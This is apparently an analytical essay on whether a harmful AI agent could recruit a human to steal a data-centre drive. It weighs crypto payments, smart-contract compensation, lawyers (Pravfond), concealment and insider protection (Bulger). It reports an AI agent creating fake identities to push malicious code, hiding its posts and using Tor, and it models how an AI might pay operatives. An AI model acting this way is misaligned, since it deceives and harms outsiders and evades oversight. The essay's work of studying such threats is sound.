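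*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that smart contracts would help a harmful AI agent recruit people, because criminals tend not to trust each other and cannot ask a judge to enforce a deal. A reward locked in a smart contract deals with both problems, and it could attract people long after the developers had shut the agent down. The position paper relies on hypothetical cases, so it is evidence that such recruitment is possible, but not that it has happened.

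Money already locked in a contract would still be there for the technician if his arrest led to the AI's shutdown. A contract holding enough money could also have kept paying John and Jane Doe after the CIA refused them.

The technician would still have to trust the code. He could see that the contract holds the money, but unless he could read the code, he would not know whether it contains an error or a way for its creator to take the money back. Marino and Juels acknowledge that some contracts have such "escape hatches". He could ask an expert to check the code, if he knew one he could safely show it to.

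### Where the money would come from

An AI agent might have a budget from its user, or it might make money in the cryptocurrency markets. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet containing a joke currency named $GOAT and promoted the currency online. Its holding rose above $1 million. An agent might also steal money. Allen and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents devised attacks that would have taken more than $4.6 million from smart contracts if carried out for real.

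Shulman suggested that an AI could hire people with stolen cryptocurrency. Patel objected that a physical person still has to open a bank account. Shulman replied that he was not describing a way to pay for a national army. Hiring a few people online costs much less, and the AI doesn't need a bank account if they accept cryptocurrency.

Shulman called much of this money hard to trace, but investigators were able to follow the proceeds of one very large theft. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week, published addresses the thieves were using, and asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions connected with those addresses. Anyone could watch the money move between them, but that did not recover it.

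This is possible because most blockchains publicly record every payment under an address instead of a name. Investigators usually learn the name when someone exchanges the coins for ordinary money, since many exchanges have to identify their customers. Marino and Juels point out that some exchanges check identities poorly and that other services hide where coins came from. But they also note that the companies behind major stablecoins, the type of money RentAHuman reportedly used at its launch, can freeze particular funds.

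Older research is mixed on how well cryptocurrency hides criminals' money. Juels and colleagues cite one study that found it hard for criminals to cash out large sums anonymously. Another found that the FBI had not located most of the bitcoin belonging to Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, even after seizing his laptop.

The technician is more exposed than the AI that pays him. An AI can spend cryptocurrency on computing power, often without proving its identity. The technician has a mortgage, so he will probably have to exchange the coins for ordinary money eventually, through an exchange that knows his name. A $5,000 payment may be small enough to attract little attention, but if the coins come from a known theft, the exchange may freeze them and report him. He could then be suspected of the theft as well, even though he knew nothing about it.

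### Money that pays out on arrest

A program can release coins when a condition is met, but it cannot keep anyone out of prison. The closest substitute is compensation. The AI could lock a large sum in a contract that pays the technician or his family if police arrest him by an agreed date, and otherwise returns the money to the AI. His family could use the money for the mortgage, bail or a lawyer.

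The earlier calculation can show how much this would take. Let M be the locked sum and s the chance he gives to its reaching someone who can use it. If he is neutral about risk, he accepts when

B > p(L − sM)

As before, the fee B is $5,000, the loss L is $200,000 and he puts the chance p of getting caught at 30%, so sM must exceed about $183,300. The table shows how much the AI must lock up as his confidence falls, and what this costs it on average if it also puts p at 30%.

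| His belief that the money will arrive and be usable (s) | Sum the AI has to lock up (M) | Average cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about $183,300 | $55,000 |
| 75% | about $244,400 | $73,300 |
| 50% | about $366,700 | $110,000 |
| 25% | about $733,300 | $220,000 |

The AI could instead raise the fee by just over $55,000 and promise nothing. This costs the same as the first row and less than the others, provided the operative keeps the fee if police catch him. If the police would take all of it, he needs a fee of about $86,000, which is still cheaper than compensation he only half believes in.

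Compensation makes more sense when the AI is more confident than he is that he won't be arrested. If it puts the chance of arrest at 5%, locking up $183,300 costs it about $9,200 on average, while he still values the offer at $55,000. The AI also has a reason to keep him from being caught, because it loses the money if he is. Its willingness to risk so much suggests that it believes the job is safe. These arguments are weaker if the AI stole the money and can easily steal more.

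The contract also needs a way to confirm the arrest. If the AI confirms it, the technician has to trust the AI again. A relative or a lawyer could do it, but they might lie, and they would be helping to carry out a criminal bargain. An oracle could search court records or news reports, but police do not announce every arrest, and the program would have to determine whether this one was connected to the drive. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can guarantee which website information came from, but not that the information is true. They also suggest that AI models acting as judges should see the whole contract, so that they can refuse to help with a criminal one. An honest oracle might therefore leave the family unpaid. Someone could set up an oracle that accepts criminal contracts, but the technician would have little reason to trust it.

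Police may also arrest the operative three years later, after the AI has got its money back. A longer contract term would protect him better but lock up the AI's money for longer.

The authorities may not be able to seize the money while the program holds it, unless it is in a stablecoin whose issuer agrees to freeze it. The money is easier to seize once it is paid out, because his family has to exchange it for money that a bank or landlord will accept. Courts in many countries can confiscate the proceeds of crime, and relatives who know where the money came from may face charges themselves. So he should probably set s well below 100%.

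The arrangement could also help convict the operative. Anyone can read an Ethereum contract, so one that named him would permanently and publicly record his part in the plan. The AI could hide his name until someone made a claim, but the claim would then link him to the contract just as prosecutors were building their case. The contract would be especially damaging if he argued that he thought the errand was innocent, because people don't usually arrange compensation for being arrested over a lawful delivery.

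Money can replace wages, pay fines and keep a family in its home. Becker's model also puts a price on lost freedom, but that price would be very high for many people with careers and children, and some would refuse at any price. A large fee in advance would reassure an operative more than a contract that pays on arrest, because he can give the money to his family before he touches the drive. That may be enough if he mainly fears leaving them poor, but if he fears prison itself, money helps only if it can buy a lower chance of prison or a shorter sentence.

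## Paying for lawyers: Russia's Pravfond

The usual way to use money to get a shorter prison sentence is to hire a good lawyer. Russia's Foundation for the Support and Protection of the Rights of Compatriots Living Abroad, or Pravfond, pays for lawyers abroad, including for people who spied or killed for the Russian state. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2026) states that Pravfond was registered in Moscow in November 2011 and that Russia founded and finances it.

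Russia agrees that it set up the foundation but describes its work very differently. Zakharova (2023), in *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's comment on the EU's decision*, called it a "strictly human rights organisation" that had never broken local law. As an example of its work, she said it had paid to fly a seriously ill baby home from Malaysia. She also said it had paid to defend Russians accused of crimes on what she called flimsy grounds, so the dispute is about which defendants it helps and why.

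Most of the evidence about Pravfond comes from two leaks to the Danish broadcaster DR. The Guardian's *Legal fund helping Russians abroad is exposed as Kremlin influence operation* (2024) drew on more than 40 internal documents. DR then obtained nearly 50,000 emails and shared them with other news organisations. Lozovsky and Laine's *Russian Foundation, Aimed at Helping ‘Compatriots’ Abroad, Supports Spies, Criminals, and Propagandists* (2025) estimates from contract numbers that Pravfond has awarded well over 1,000 grants. Reporters found more than 360 of them, worth about $16,500 on average. Some paid for ordinary help, such as lawyers in custody disputes, and others paid for propaganda.

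Pravfond did not answer the reporters' questions. In *Sanctioned Russian Propaganda Body Funded EU-Based Analyst’s Presentation to Global Security Conference*, Levchak and Myroniuk (2026) checked the emails about one recipient, a historian, by examining the files' metadata, comparing signatures and matching details with real events. The historian denied making the applications they asked him about and suggested that someone had faked them.

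The Council of the EU's *11th package of sanctions on Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2023) lists Pravfond for supporting Russian foreign policy, and the EU's 2026 sanctions decision lists it for propaganda. Neither text mentions paying for spies' lawyers. That claim is based on the leaks and on Western security services, which regard Pravfond as a safety net for Russian agents in legal trouble, according to Gallagher's *The links between lawyers in Ireland and Putin's soft-power agency* (2025).

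### Who got help and what became of them

The figure for Vadim Krasikov below comes from Kyiv Post, which cites The Guardian. The other figures and outcomes come from Lozovsky and Laine.

| Defendant | Accusation | Reported funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yury Mel | War crimes in the Soviet crackdown in Lithuania, 1991 | At least €111,000 | Seven-year sentence; returned to Russia after release |
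| Vadim Krasikov | Murder in Berlin, 2019 | €60,000 | Convicted |
| Alexander Franchetti | Leading an armed group in Crimea, 2014 | More than 3.4 million roubles ($37,000) | Acquitted and left for Russia; later sentenced in his absence |
| Mikhail Golovatov | War crimes in the same crackdown as Mel | More than $30,000 | 12-year sentence in his absence; died in 2022 |
| Sergejs Sidorovs | Spying in Latvia | €5,000 | Seven-year sentence, under appeal in 2025 |
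| Algirdas Paleckis | Spying in Lithuania | A small grant | Five-and-a-half-year sentence |

Sidorovs most resembles the data centre technician. He was a taxi driver whom Russia recruited through a Telegram channel. Prosecutors said he photographed military sites and plotted to bomb a drone testing site near Riga. Pravfond gave him a twelfth of what it reportedly paid Krasikov's lawyer, but this was still more help than the CIA gave the six Iranian informants. The money did not keep him out of prison, and Latvia has since put him on trial in a second espionage case.

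Franchetti did better. Czech police detained him at Prague airport in 2021 at Ukraine's request, and Pravfond awarded grants for several lawyers and a translator. A higher court refused to extradite him, and another acquitted him of new Czech charges in October 2022. He went to Russia before the prosecutors' appeal was heard, and the next year a court overturned the acquittal. Good lawyers may have given him time to leave, but nobody can tell how much they contributed, and some of the grant money may never have reached them.

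Pravfond also lobbied diplomats on behalf of Simeon Boikov, an activist in Sydney who took refuge in the Russian consulate after injuring an elderly supporter of Ukraine. It appears to have pushed for the 2023 decree that made him a Russian citizen.

These cases show that Russia sometimes pays, but not how often, because the emails contain little about people who were arrested and never asked for help. Lozovsky and Laine do not report that Russia promised any of these defendants a lawyer before they acted. According to VSquare, Franchetti urgently looked for somebody to pay his lawyers after his arrest, so he probably had no prior arrangement. Edward Lucas, an analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Lozovsky and Laine that the payments send a message to others: "We've got your back." That is plausible, but none of the cases shows that someone took a risk because of that message.

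### What a lawyer is worth to the technician

If police arrest the technician, the AI's money could pay for bail, support for his family, expert witnesses, an appeal and a lawyer with time to prepare. It could not undo the arrest, get his job back or guarantee an acquittal. Courts in the United States and many other countries appoint lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one, so as far as representation goes, the money would only get him a better lawyer than the one the court would appoint.

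Suppose a better lawyer would reduce his loss by a quarter on average, from $200,000 to $150,000. If he puts the chance of getting caught at 30%, his expected loss falls from $60,000 to $45,000, which is still nine times his $5,000 fee. He should accept only if he thinks the chance of getting caught is below 2.5% without the lawyer, or below about 3.3% with one. So even a completely reliable promise of a lawyer would change the decision of very few people who weigh the danger carefully.

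### A payer who wants silence

After his arrest, the technician's most valuable asset is what he knows about the AI. Prosecutors often offer a lighter sentence in exchange for information, but the AI wants him to say nothing. Suppose he would lose $150,000 on average by going to trial with the better lawyer, but only $60,000 by taking a deal. If that lawyer talks him out of the deal to please the AI, he loses an extra $90,000, and he would have done better with a court-appointed lawyer who advised him to take it.

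The Paleckis case shows how much a defendant can gain by cooperating. Paleckis and another man had agreed to give Russia the home addresses of judges and prosecutors in the trial over the 1991 crackdown. The other man cooperated with the Lithuanian authorities, who released him from criminal responsibility. Paleckis, who received a grant from Pravfond, was sentenced to prison. The two men may have played different parts, and Lozovsky and Laine do not report that Pravfond told anyone to stay silent. But a defendant in Paleckis's position would want a lawyer who was free to recommend cooperation.

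The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(f), which most US states have adopted in some form, addresses this conflict. It lets a lawyer accept payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgement or relationship with the client, and the lawyer keeps the client's information confidential. Another of the association's rules lets the client decide how to plead. A lawyer who follows these rules has to tell the technician about any offer from prosecutors, even if the AI objects.

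The rules work less well if the lawyer hopes for more business from the same payer, since the technician can't easily tell biased advice from honest advice. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in Wood v. Georgia (1981). A court had fined employees of an adult cinema and bookshop for distributing obscene material, and they faced jail because they had not paid. Their employer had kept its promise to provide a lawyer but not its promise to pay the fines. The Supreme Court suspected that the lawyer had sought a ruling useful to the employer instead of asking for smaller fines, and sent the case back for a judge to investigate.

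An AI would also care about confidentiality, because it would want to know what the police have found. Reporters found details from Paleckis's case file in Pravfond's emails, along with an appeal judgment that described the Russian intelligence operation. Lozovsky and Laine do not say how Pravfond got them or whether Paleckis agreed. If the technician's lawyer sent similar papers to whoever was paying, the AI could learn how close investigators were.

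The rule also depends on the lawyer knowing who is paying. Boikov's wife applied to Pravfond for legal aid at least three times, and Pravfond helped him at least once. But his former lawyer said that only Boikov or his wife had ever paid him and that he had never dealt with Pravfond.

### What the technician can be convicted of

How badly the technician needs a lawyer depends partly on what he knew. English law protects an innocent agent, such as a courier who thinks he is delivering an ordinary parcel. But Krook explains that a person who knows he is helping with a crime can face the same charge as the person who commits it. This is true even when an AI gave the instructions and no court can try it.

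The technician has already said that taking the drive is theft, so he can't claim to be an innocent agent. His messages would make it easy to prove that he knew. Krook points out that courts can order AI chat logs to be preserved and that prosecutors might use them against a user who plans a crime. The technician's logs would be just as useful against him, especially if the AI had answered his objection by offering him a lawyer.

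The technician might also be the only person prosecuted. Krook considers an AI agent that commits a crime its user never asked for. The user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the law treats the AI as software or property. That leaves the people the AI hired, who are liable if they knew enough. This is simplified, since a prosecutor might argue that the user or developer was reckless. An ordinary courier can often offer to testify against the person who hired him, but the technician may have no such person to name. He could still offer his messages and payment details, which investigators would want if they were trying to find the AI and shut it down.

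To close this gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and the people AI agents hire when the risks are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. If a country adopted this, even someone who did an errand in good faith might need a lawyer. A recruiter could then offer legal cover to people who think the work is lawful, although the offer would still make some of them suspicious.

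### How an AI would pay the bill

Because the AI is not a legal person, it cannot sign an agreement with a law firm or open a bank account in its own name. It would need a human donor or a front organisation.

A donor would have to explain why he was interested in the technician's case. If he knew where the money came from, he would be taking a risk too and might also want protection. He could also talk to the police.

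A front organisation needs people to run it and a believable reason to pay, and Pravfond's everyday work provides the reason. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist who studies the Russian security services, told Lozovsky and Laine that a steady flow of legal services to ordinary Russians makes it easier to hide spies among them. A charity that appeared after the technician's arrest and had never helped anyone else would attract more attention. An AI could build up a charity with real clients over several years, but that would be a very expensive way to obtain one drive.

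The lawyer also has reasons to ask where the money comes from, even though many countries require detailed checks mainly for transactions such as property sales and require less of lawyers who defend people in court. A lawyer who knowingly accepts the proceeds of a crime may be committing a crime, and the state may take the fee. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that defendants have no constitutional right to pay lawyers with money the government is entitled to confiscate. An AI that paid with stolen cryptocurrency could therefore leave the technician without a lawyer halfway through his trial.

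Even Pravfond has had trouble getting money to people. In 2022, Irish banks refused to release its funds to a Dublin solicitor who gave free advice to Russians, although Gallagher found nothing to suggest she had broken the law. Pravfond's records show that it sent an instalment to her account in Moscow. The EU froze Pravfond's assets in 2023. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit told Levchak and Myroniuk that accepting money from a sanctioned organisation would be "prohibited in most cases". Grants continued to reach people in at least 11 EU countries, but not always in full. Lozovsky and Laine found that after the sanctions Pravfond awarded at least €78,240 to a German association that offered legal advice, but documents show it received €36,717.

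### A retainer and a pledge

A retainer is money that a client or someone else pays a lawyer in advance. The technician can check that the retainer exists by calling the lawyer, provided he finds the number himself, since an AI could invent a law firm. Like money locked in a smart contract, the retainer would still be there if the AI were shut down.

But the operative would have to explain why he needs a defence lawyer before anything has happened. Lawyers are not allowed to help plan a theft, and in the United States attorney-client privilege does not cover conversations meant to further a crime. If he tells the truth, an honest lawyer will refuse, and the conversation could become evidence against him. As with compensation for arrest, it would be simpler for the AI to pay him more in advance, which would also let him choose a lawyer whom the AI could not influence.

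A pledge to pay for a lawyer later doesn't require an operative to reveal anything in advance, but he can't check it, so he would have to judge it by what the payer has done for others. Pravfond can point to its record, and its draft annual report for 2022 presented Boikov's case as a success. But it chooses whom to help. Gallagher reports that lawyers asked it for €12,000 and later €60,000 to represent the editor of a Russian-language newspaper in Ireland, and that the editor said Pravfond turned the requests down.

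The cost of a pledge is also hard to predict. Pravfond paid Mel's lawyers over several years, and their fees came to more than 20 times what it gave Sidorovs. An AI that promised to pay for the technician's defence "whatever it costs" would have to keep finding money throughout the trial and any appeals. During that time, the technician's best chance of a shorter sentence might be to help the police find the AI.

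## Hiding an operative: the US witness protection programme

If the technician helped the police and someone threatened to kill him for it, the US government might hide him. Its Witness Security Program moves endangered witnesses to new towns, usually under new names. Congress authorised the programme in 1970, and it started in 1971. The U.S. Marshals Service, which runs it, reports in *Witness Security* that it has protected more than 19,250 witnesses and family members since then. An AI that promised to hide an operative would be promising roughly what these people get.

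### What the Marshals provide

The Marshals typically give a witness a new identity, money for basic living expenses and medical care. They guard him around the clock when he returns to a dangerous place, such as the court where he testifies. The U.S. Marshals Service's *FY 2027 Performance Budget* (2026) describes his new papers as "authentic documentation". A clerk who looks up the new name will find a matching government record.

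Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, the government can also house the witness, move his furniture and support him until he can support himself. His new life may be modest, since an archived Department of Justice manual, *Witness Services*, commits the Marshals to helping him find "one reasonable job opportunity".

Few people qualify for the programme. A witness has to be essential to a specific case and face a threat of violence. Psychologists assess every adult in the household, and the Justice Department weighs the need for the testimony against the danger the witness might pose to his new neighbours. The technician could fail the first requirement, because he would need a defendant to testify against and no court can try the AI.

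The Marshals also interview each candidate and explain which services not to expect. The Department of Justice's *Witness Security*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, bars investigators and prosecutors from promising a place in the programme. Promises made without approval from the office that decides on admissions "will not be honored". An AI recruiter that tells a technician "You will be safe" is making the kind of promise the department forbids its own staff to make.

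Every adult who enters the programme signs a memorandum listing what the government will provide and what he must do in return. He agrees to testify, commit no crimes, keep his protection secret, meet his legal debts and report his address and activities regularly. If he seriously breaks the agreement, the government can end his protection, and no court can review that decision. He also can't sue if the government refuses to protect him. He can complain through an internal procedure, which must give him access to someone not involved in his case. This leaves him almost as dependent on the government's good faith as the Does were on the CIA's, although he has its commitments in writing.

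"No Witness Security Program participant, following program guidelines," the Marshals write, "has been harmed or killed while under the active protection" of the service. Elsewhere on the same page they drop the final condition and say that no participant who follows the guidelines "has ever been harmed or killed". The longer version excludes people who have left the programme or been expelled from it. Both versions exclude people who broke the rules, and one rule is to take all necessary steps to avoid detection, so the Marshals could blame many discoveries on the witness. Outsiders have no list of cases to check. Still, if the claim is roughly right, the programme has kept thousands of people safe from violent criminals.

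### Hiding from the government itself

The programme does not hide participants from the police. If a participant is under investigation for a serious crime, the Justice Department must give the police his identity, location, fingerprints and criminal record when they ask. It may also reveal his location to someone who has won a lawsuit against him and can't get him to pay.

The technician would have to hide from the same government that helps witnesses hide from criminals. That government issues passports, keeps fingerprint records and runs the police. The Marshals would be among those looking for him, because they also hunt federal fugitives, using "financial and technical surveillance", according to their budget. In October 2025 they took over the American office of INTERPOL, the international police organisation.

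An AI could give an operative a new name, but it could not make a government vouch for that name. False papers may satisfy a landlord but fail when an official checks them against the issuer's records. A very capable AI might try to plant a false record in a government database, but that record would have to match other agencies' records for the rest of his life, and an auditor who found it would be able to find him. Another government could give him genuine papers, but he would then depend on that government.

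His face and fingerprints would also stay the same. His employer probably has his photograph from his access badge, and the police may take fingerprints from the rack that held the drive.

Concealment has to go on working, too. Suppose the police have identified the technician and he goes into hiding, and that each year there is a chance h that they find him. The chance that he is still free after n years is

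k = (1 − h)ⁿ

| Chance of discovery each year | Still free after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

In the original example, the operative needed to be about 92% sure that the protection would work. To be that sure of staying free for ten years, he has to believe his yearly risk of being caught is below about 0.8%. The real risk would vary, and might fall as detectives move on to other cases and jump whenever he sees a doctor or phones his mother. But he can't wait for the case to expire, because in the United States the time limit for bringing federal charges does not run while a suspect is fleeing from justice.

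Even perfect concealment would cost him too much. If he earns $60,000 a year and has to leave his job, his lost pay will exceed the roughly $16,700 he can afford to lose in less than four months. An AI would help him more by preventing the police from identifying him, so he could stay at home and keep working. But it controls little of the evidence at the data centre, and he could not tell whether its precautions had lowered his risk or whether nobody had checked the racks yet.

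### What data reveal about protected people

The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) examined how well the FBI protects its staff, informants and operations from "ubiquitous technical surveillance". The FBI uses this term for the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations. The data come from cameras, phones, payments, travel records and online activity. Some officials at the FBI and CIA described the threat to their work as "existential".

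The most serious case in the audit dates from 2018, when the FBI was investigating El Chapo's drug cartel. Someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official who worked there. The hacker used the official's phone number to get his call records and location data, then used the city's camera system to follow him and identify the people he met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses, and killed some of them.

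The inspector general does not say how many people died, and the public version of the audit omits many details. It is also unclear whether the hacker broke into the official's phone or got the data some other way. Reuters originally published *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) with a headline about hacked phones, then corrected it to "used phone data".

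The hacker did not need the informants' names, because the official led the cartel to them. Anyone who keeps in touch with a hidden person creates this risk. The Marshals reduce it by keeping a witness's new location from the prosecutor and the investigators on his case. An AI would have to send the technician messages and money, and investigators who found the AI's accounts could trace these to him.

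Investigators need very little data to identify someone once they have something to compare it with. The inspector general cites research from 2015 in which four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90% of the time, although the records contained no names. The research doesn't show that investigators could recognise somebody who had changed his card, his name and his town. In another case, the head of a crime family suspected that an employee was informing for the FBI, so he searched the man's call log for numbers that might belong to law enforcement.

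The cartel and the crime boss had to hire a hacker or get hold of somebody's phone records. Police can obtain many of the same records with a court order. The FBI trains its agents to avoid leaving such trails, but it was still struggling to avoid them. In 2022 the inspector general called its response to the problem "disjointed and inconsistent", and three years later still considered its planning inadequate. DOJ OIG (2026) again included this kind of surveillance among the threats facing the department. The inspector general was studying the exposure of FBI operations, so these findings don't show how often fugitives get caught. But the technician would be trying to avoid the same mistakes for years, while frightened and untrained.

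The technician's family would make him harder to hide. The witness programme can move close relatives along with a witness, and a 2013 fact sheet from the U.S. Marshals Service listed 8,500 witnesses and 9,900 family members. Before it admits a parent, the government has to consider whether the move would damage a child's relationship with the parent who stays behind. If the technician has a wife and two children, the AI has to hide four people, three of whom have done nothing wrong and may refuse to go. If he goes alone, the police can wait for him to contact his family.

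### Hiding the recruiter

An AI can hide itself far more easily than it can hide a human operative, because it has no face to recognise and no relatives to phone. In July 2026, some AI agents hid behind people they had invented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, according to its *Incident Report*. It ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

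In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of its replies to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic later called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

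The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't say how much the agent understood that the people were real.

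Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but those runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

This shows that an agent can invent several people within days, without being told to, and use them to put pressure on a stranger, but not that it can give a wanted man a new life. The false identities consisted of accounts and messages, and didn't have to rent a flat, see a dentist or give fingerprints. They only had to last long enough to get one piece of code approved, and they failed to do that. The agent had also used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and the Tor traffic alerted AISI's security team.

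An AI that hides itself well can leave the technician worse off. He has less information to trade for a lighter sentence, and he can't find the AI if it stops answering. If the AI had posed as an organisation he trusted, he would turn to that organisation for help and find that nobody there knew who he was.

The AI's and the operative's interests do overlap for a while, because as long as he could lead the police to the AI, it benefits if they don't find him. But hiding him takes money and attention for years, whereas abandoning the accounts it used with him takes almost no money or effort. Once it has abandoned them, he can tell the police much less about where to look, and the AI has much less reason to care whether they catch him.

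### What the technician could check

Before he takes the drive, the technician can count the cash and visit the flat where he is supposed to hide. He can inspect a new passport too, but he can only find out whether it works by showing it to an official, and he may be arrested on the spot if it is rejected. He also can't check which cameras will record him, how carefully the police will search, or whether the AI has told anyone else about the flat.

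A witness cannot check everything either. He doesn't run the databases that hold his new name, and he has to trust the Marshals to keep his location secret. But he can meet them, ask a lawyer to read the memorandum, and consider that the programme has existed for more than fifty years. The technician would have only the AI's description of a service that nobody is known to have used.

The operative would also need the AI's help for as long as he stayed hidden. Somebody would have to pay his rent, replace expired papers, invent a previous employer when a new one asked for references and warn him if the police got close. The Justice Department accepts responsibility for a witness's safety long after he has testified. Even if the Marshals have ended his protection, the department will consider helping him again when his past cooperation puts him in immediate danger through no fault of his own.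 It keeps his file, so it can do this even if the official who first moved him has retired.

An AI's help could stop without warning. AISI shut down all its runs within about an hour of the alert, and anyone depending on one of those agents would have lost touch with it that morning. The reused accounts suggest that one agent could leave instructions for another to carry on. But a note giving the technician's identity and address would be just as useful to the police, and the next agent might have no interest in helping him.

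He might not even know that the AI was gone. If detectives took over its account, they could write to him under the same name and suggest a meeting.

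## Protection from inside an institution: the FBI and Whitey Bulger

James "Whitey" Bulger ran an organised crime group in Boston from the 1970s to the 1990s. For years, an FBI agent named John Connolly protected Bulger and his partner, Stephen Flemmi, from other investigators. A recruiter that promises to get a case dropped, or to warn an operative before the police arrive, is offering the same kind of protection.

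### What Connolly did

Bulger and Flemmi led the Winter Hill Gang and, according to the FBI, also informed on their rivals in the Mafia. Bulger's lawyers denied that he was ever an informant and said he only paid for information. Connolly, who handled Bulger and Flemmi, worked in the FBI's Boston office from 1973 to 1990. In *United States v. Flemmi*, the appeals judge Selya (2000) recounts Flemmi's claim that Connolly and his supervisor, John Morris, warned him about wiretaps and stonewalled investigators. In 1979, when federal prosecutor Jeremiah O'Sullivan was about to charge a group of people with fixing races, the two agents told him that Flemmi was an informant. O'Sullivan charged others but not Flemmi.

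Witnesses said the gang paid Connolly more than $230,000 in cash and gifts over the years for this help (Thompson, 2016, *United States v. Bulger*).

Some of what Connolly told the gang led to murders. *United States v. Connolly* (Lipez, 2003) summarises testimony that he told Bulger that Richard Castucci and Brian Halloran had given the FBI information about gang members. John Martorano, one of the gang's killers, murdered Castucci. Bulger shot Halloran and the man driving him. Martorano also testified that Connolly said FBI agents were about to put pressure on an associate, John Callahan, and that they would all go to prison for life "if something doesn't happen to John Callahan". Martorano lured Callahan to Florida and killed him there with an accomplice.

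Much of this testimony came from criminals who had made deals with prosecutors. In 2002, a federal jury found the charges about the leaked names "not proven". But Lipez points out that the jurors may have believed the leaks happened and doubted only that they legally counted as obstruction of justice. A Florida jury later convicted Connolly over the murder of a businessman who had dealings with the gang.

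The data centre technician would be in Callahan's position rather than Bulger's. Connolly protected the people who paid him, and Callahan was a danger to them because of what he knew. An AI with a source inside the police could learn that the technician was thinking of cooperating, which could make him less safe.

### The tip and the flight

Connolly retired in 1990, and the FBI soon stopped using Bulger and Flemmi as informants. A grand jury then began investigating them. According to Bulger's right-hand man, Kevin Weeks, Connolly came to a liquor store the gang had extorted from its owners on 23 December 1994. He led Weeks into the walk-in refrigerator, where a bug would have trouble picking up their voices, and told him that indictments were coming and that agents planned arrests over the holidays. Connolly said he had heard this from a senior FBI official who was still serving, and that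 only four people in the FBI knew.

Weeks passed on the warning, and Bulger fled. (Selya, writing before Weeks testified, dated the warning to August 1994.) The grand jury issued the indictment on 10 January 1995. Police arrested Flemmi that month, but they did not find Bulger until June 2011, when he was living under a false name in Santa Monica, California.

In 2013, a jury found that Bulger had taken part in eleven murders, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison. Fellow inmates killed him in 2018. Flemmi pleaded guilty in 2003 to twelve murders and received life sentences, but by cooperating he avoided a possible death penalty in two states. Connolly received 121 months in federal prison for racketeering, obstructing justice and lying to an FBI agent, and was serving his Florida sentence when Bulger went on trial.

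One warning therefore let Bulger stay free for more than sixteen years, after a long criminal career under FBI protection. But he had paid an official for years to get this help, whereas the technician needs help with a single theft.

### Why the promise did not bind prosecutors

Flemmi also claimed to have a legal promise. In 1980, he and Bulger scouted a Mafia base on Prince Street in Boston so that the FBI could plant a microphone there. He said Connolly and Morris assured him that prosecutors would never use the recordings against him. Lawyers call this use immunity, which limits the evidence prosecutors can use against a person but does not prevent a prosecution.

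The trial judge, Mark Wolf, found that the agents had made this promise and that it also covered two later bugs. He barred the government from using the recordings against Flemmi. But he found in *United States v. Salemme* (D. Mass. 1999) that nobody had promised Flemmi immunity from prosecution.

The government appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, and won. Judge Selya assumed that the agents had made the promise and asked whether they had the power to make it. To enforce such a promise, a defendant must show that he relied on it to his detriment and that the person who made it had actual authority to do so. Apparent authority is generally not enough against the federal government, so an informant can lose even if he reasonably believed that the agent spoke for the prosecutors.

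No law or regulation expressly gave FBI agents this authority. Flemmi argued that it came with their job of recruiting informants, but Selya replied that they could recruit with other incentives, such as money or a good word at sentencing. Selya also reasoned that Congress gave the power to prosecute, or not to, to United States Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, and that the FBI's power to investigate includes neither. The FBI's own manual told agents not to promise immunity. Selya quoted an earlier court's fear that without such limits "a minor government functionary hidden in the recesses of an obscure department" could shield a terrible criminal.

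Flemmi also argued that O'Sullivan, who did have power over prosecutions, had approved the promise. But O'Sullivan had agreed only to leave Flemmi out of the race-fixing case, a year before the agents supposedly made the promise about Prince Street. Selya mentioned a narrow exception for cases in which breaking an unauthorised promise would make a prosecution fundamentally unfair, but said Flemmi's case did not come close to qualifying.

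This problem also affects people with much less to hide. In a case that reached the Tenth Circuit, a drug suspect named Lilly became an informant after state agents suggested cooperating would help her. Federal prosecutors charged her about eighteen months later. She believed investigators had promised her immunity, but the trial judge held that neither the state agents nor the federal Drug Enforcement Administration could bind the United States.

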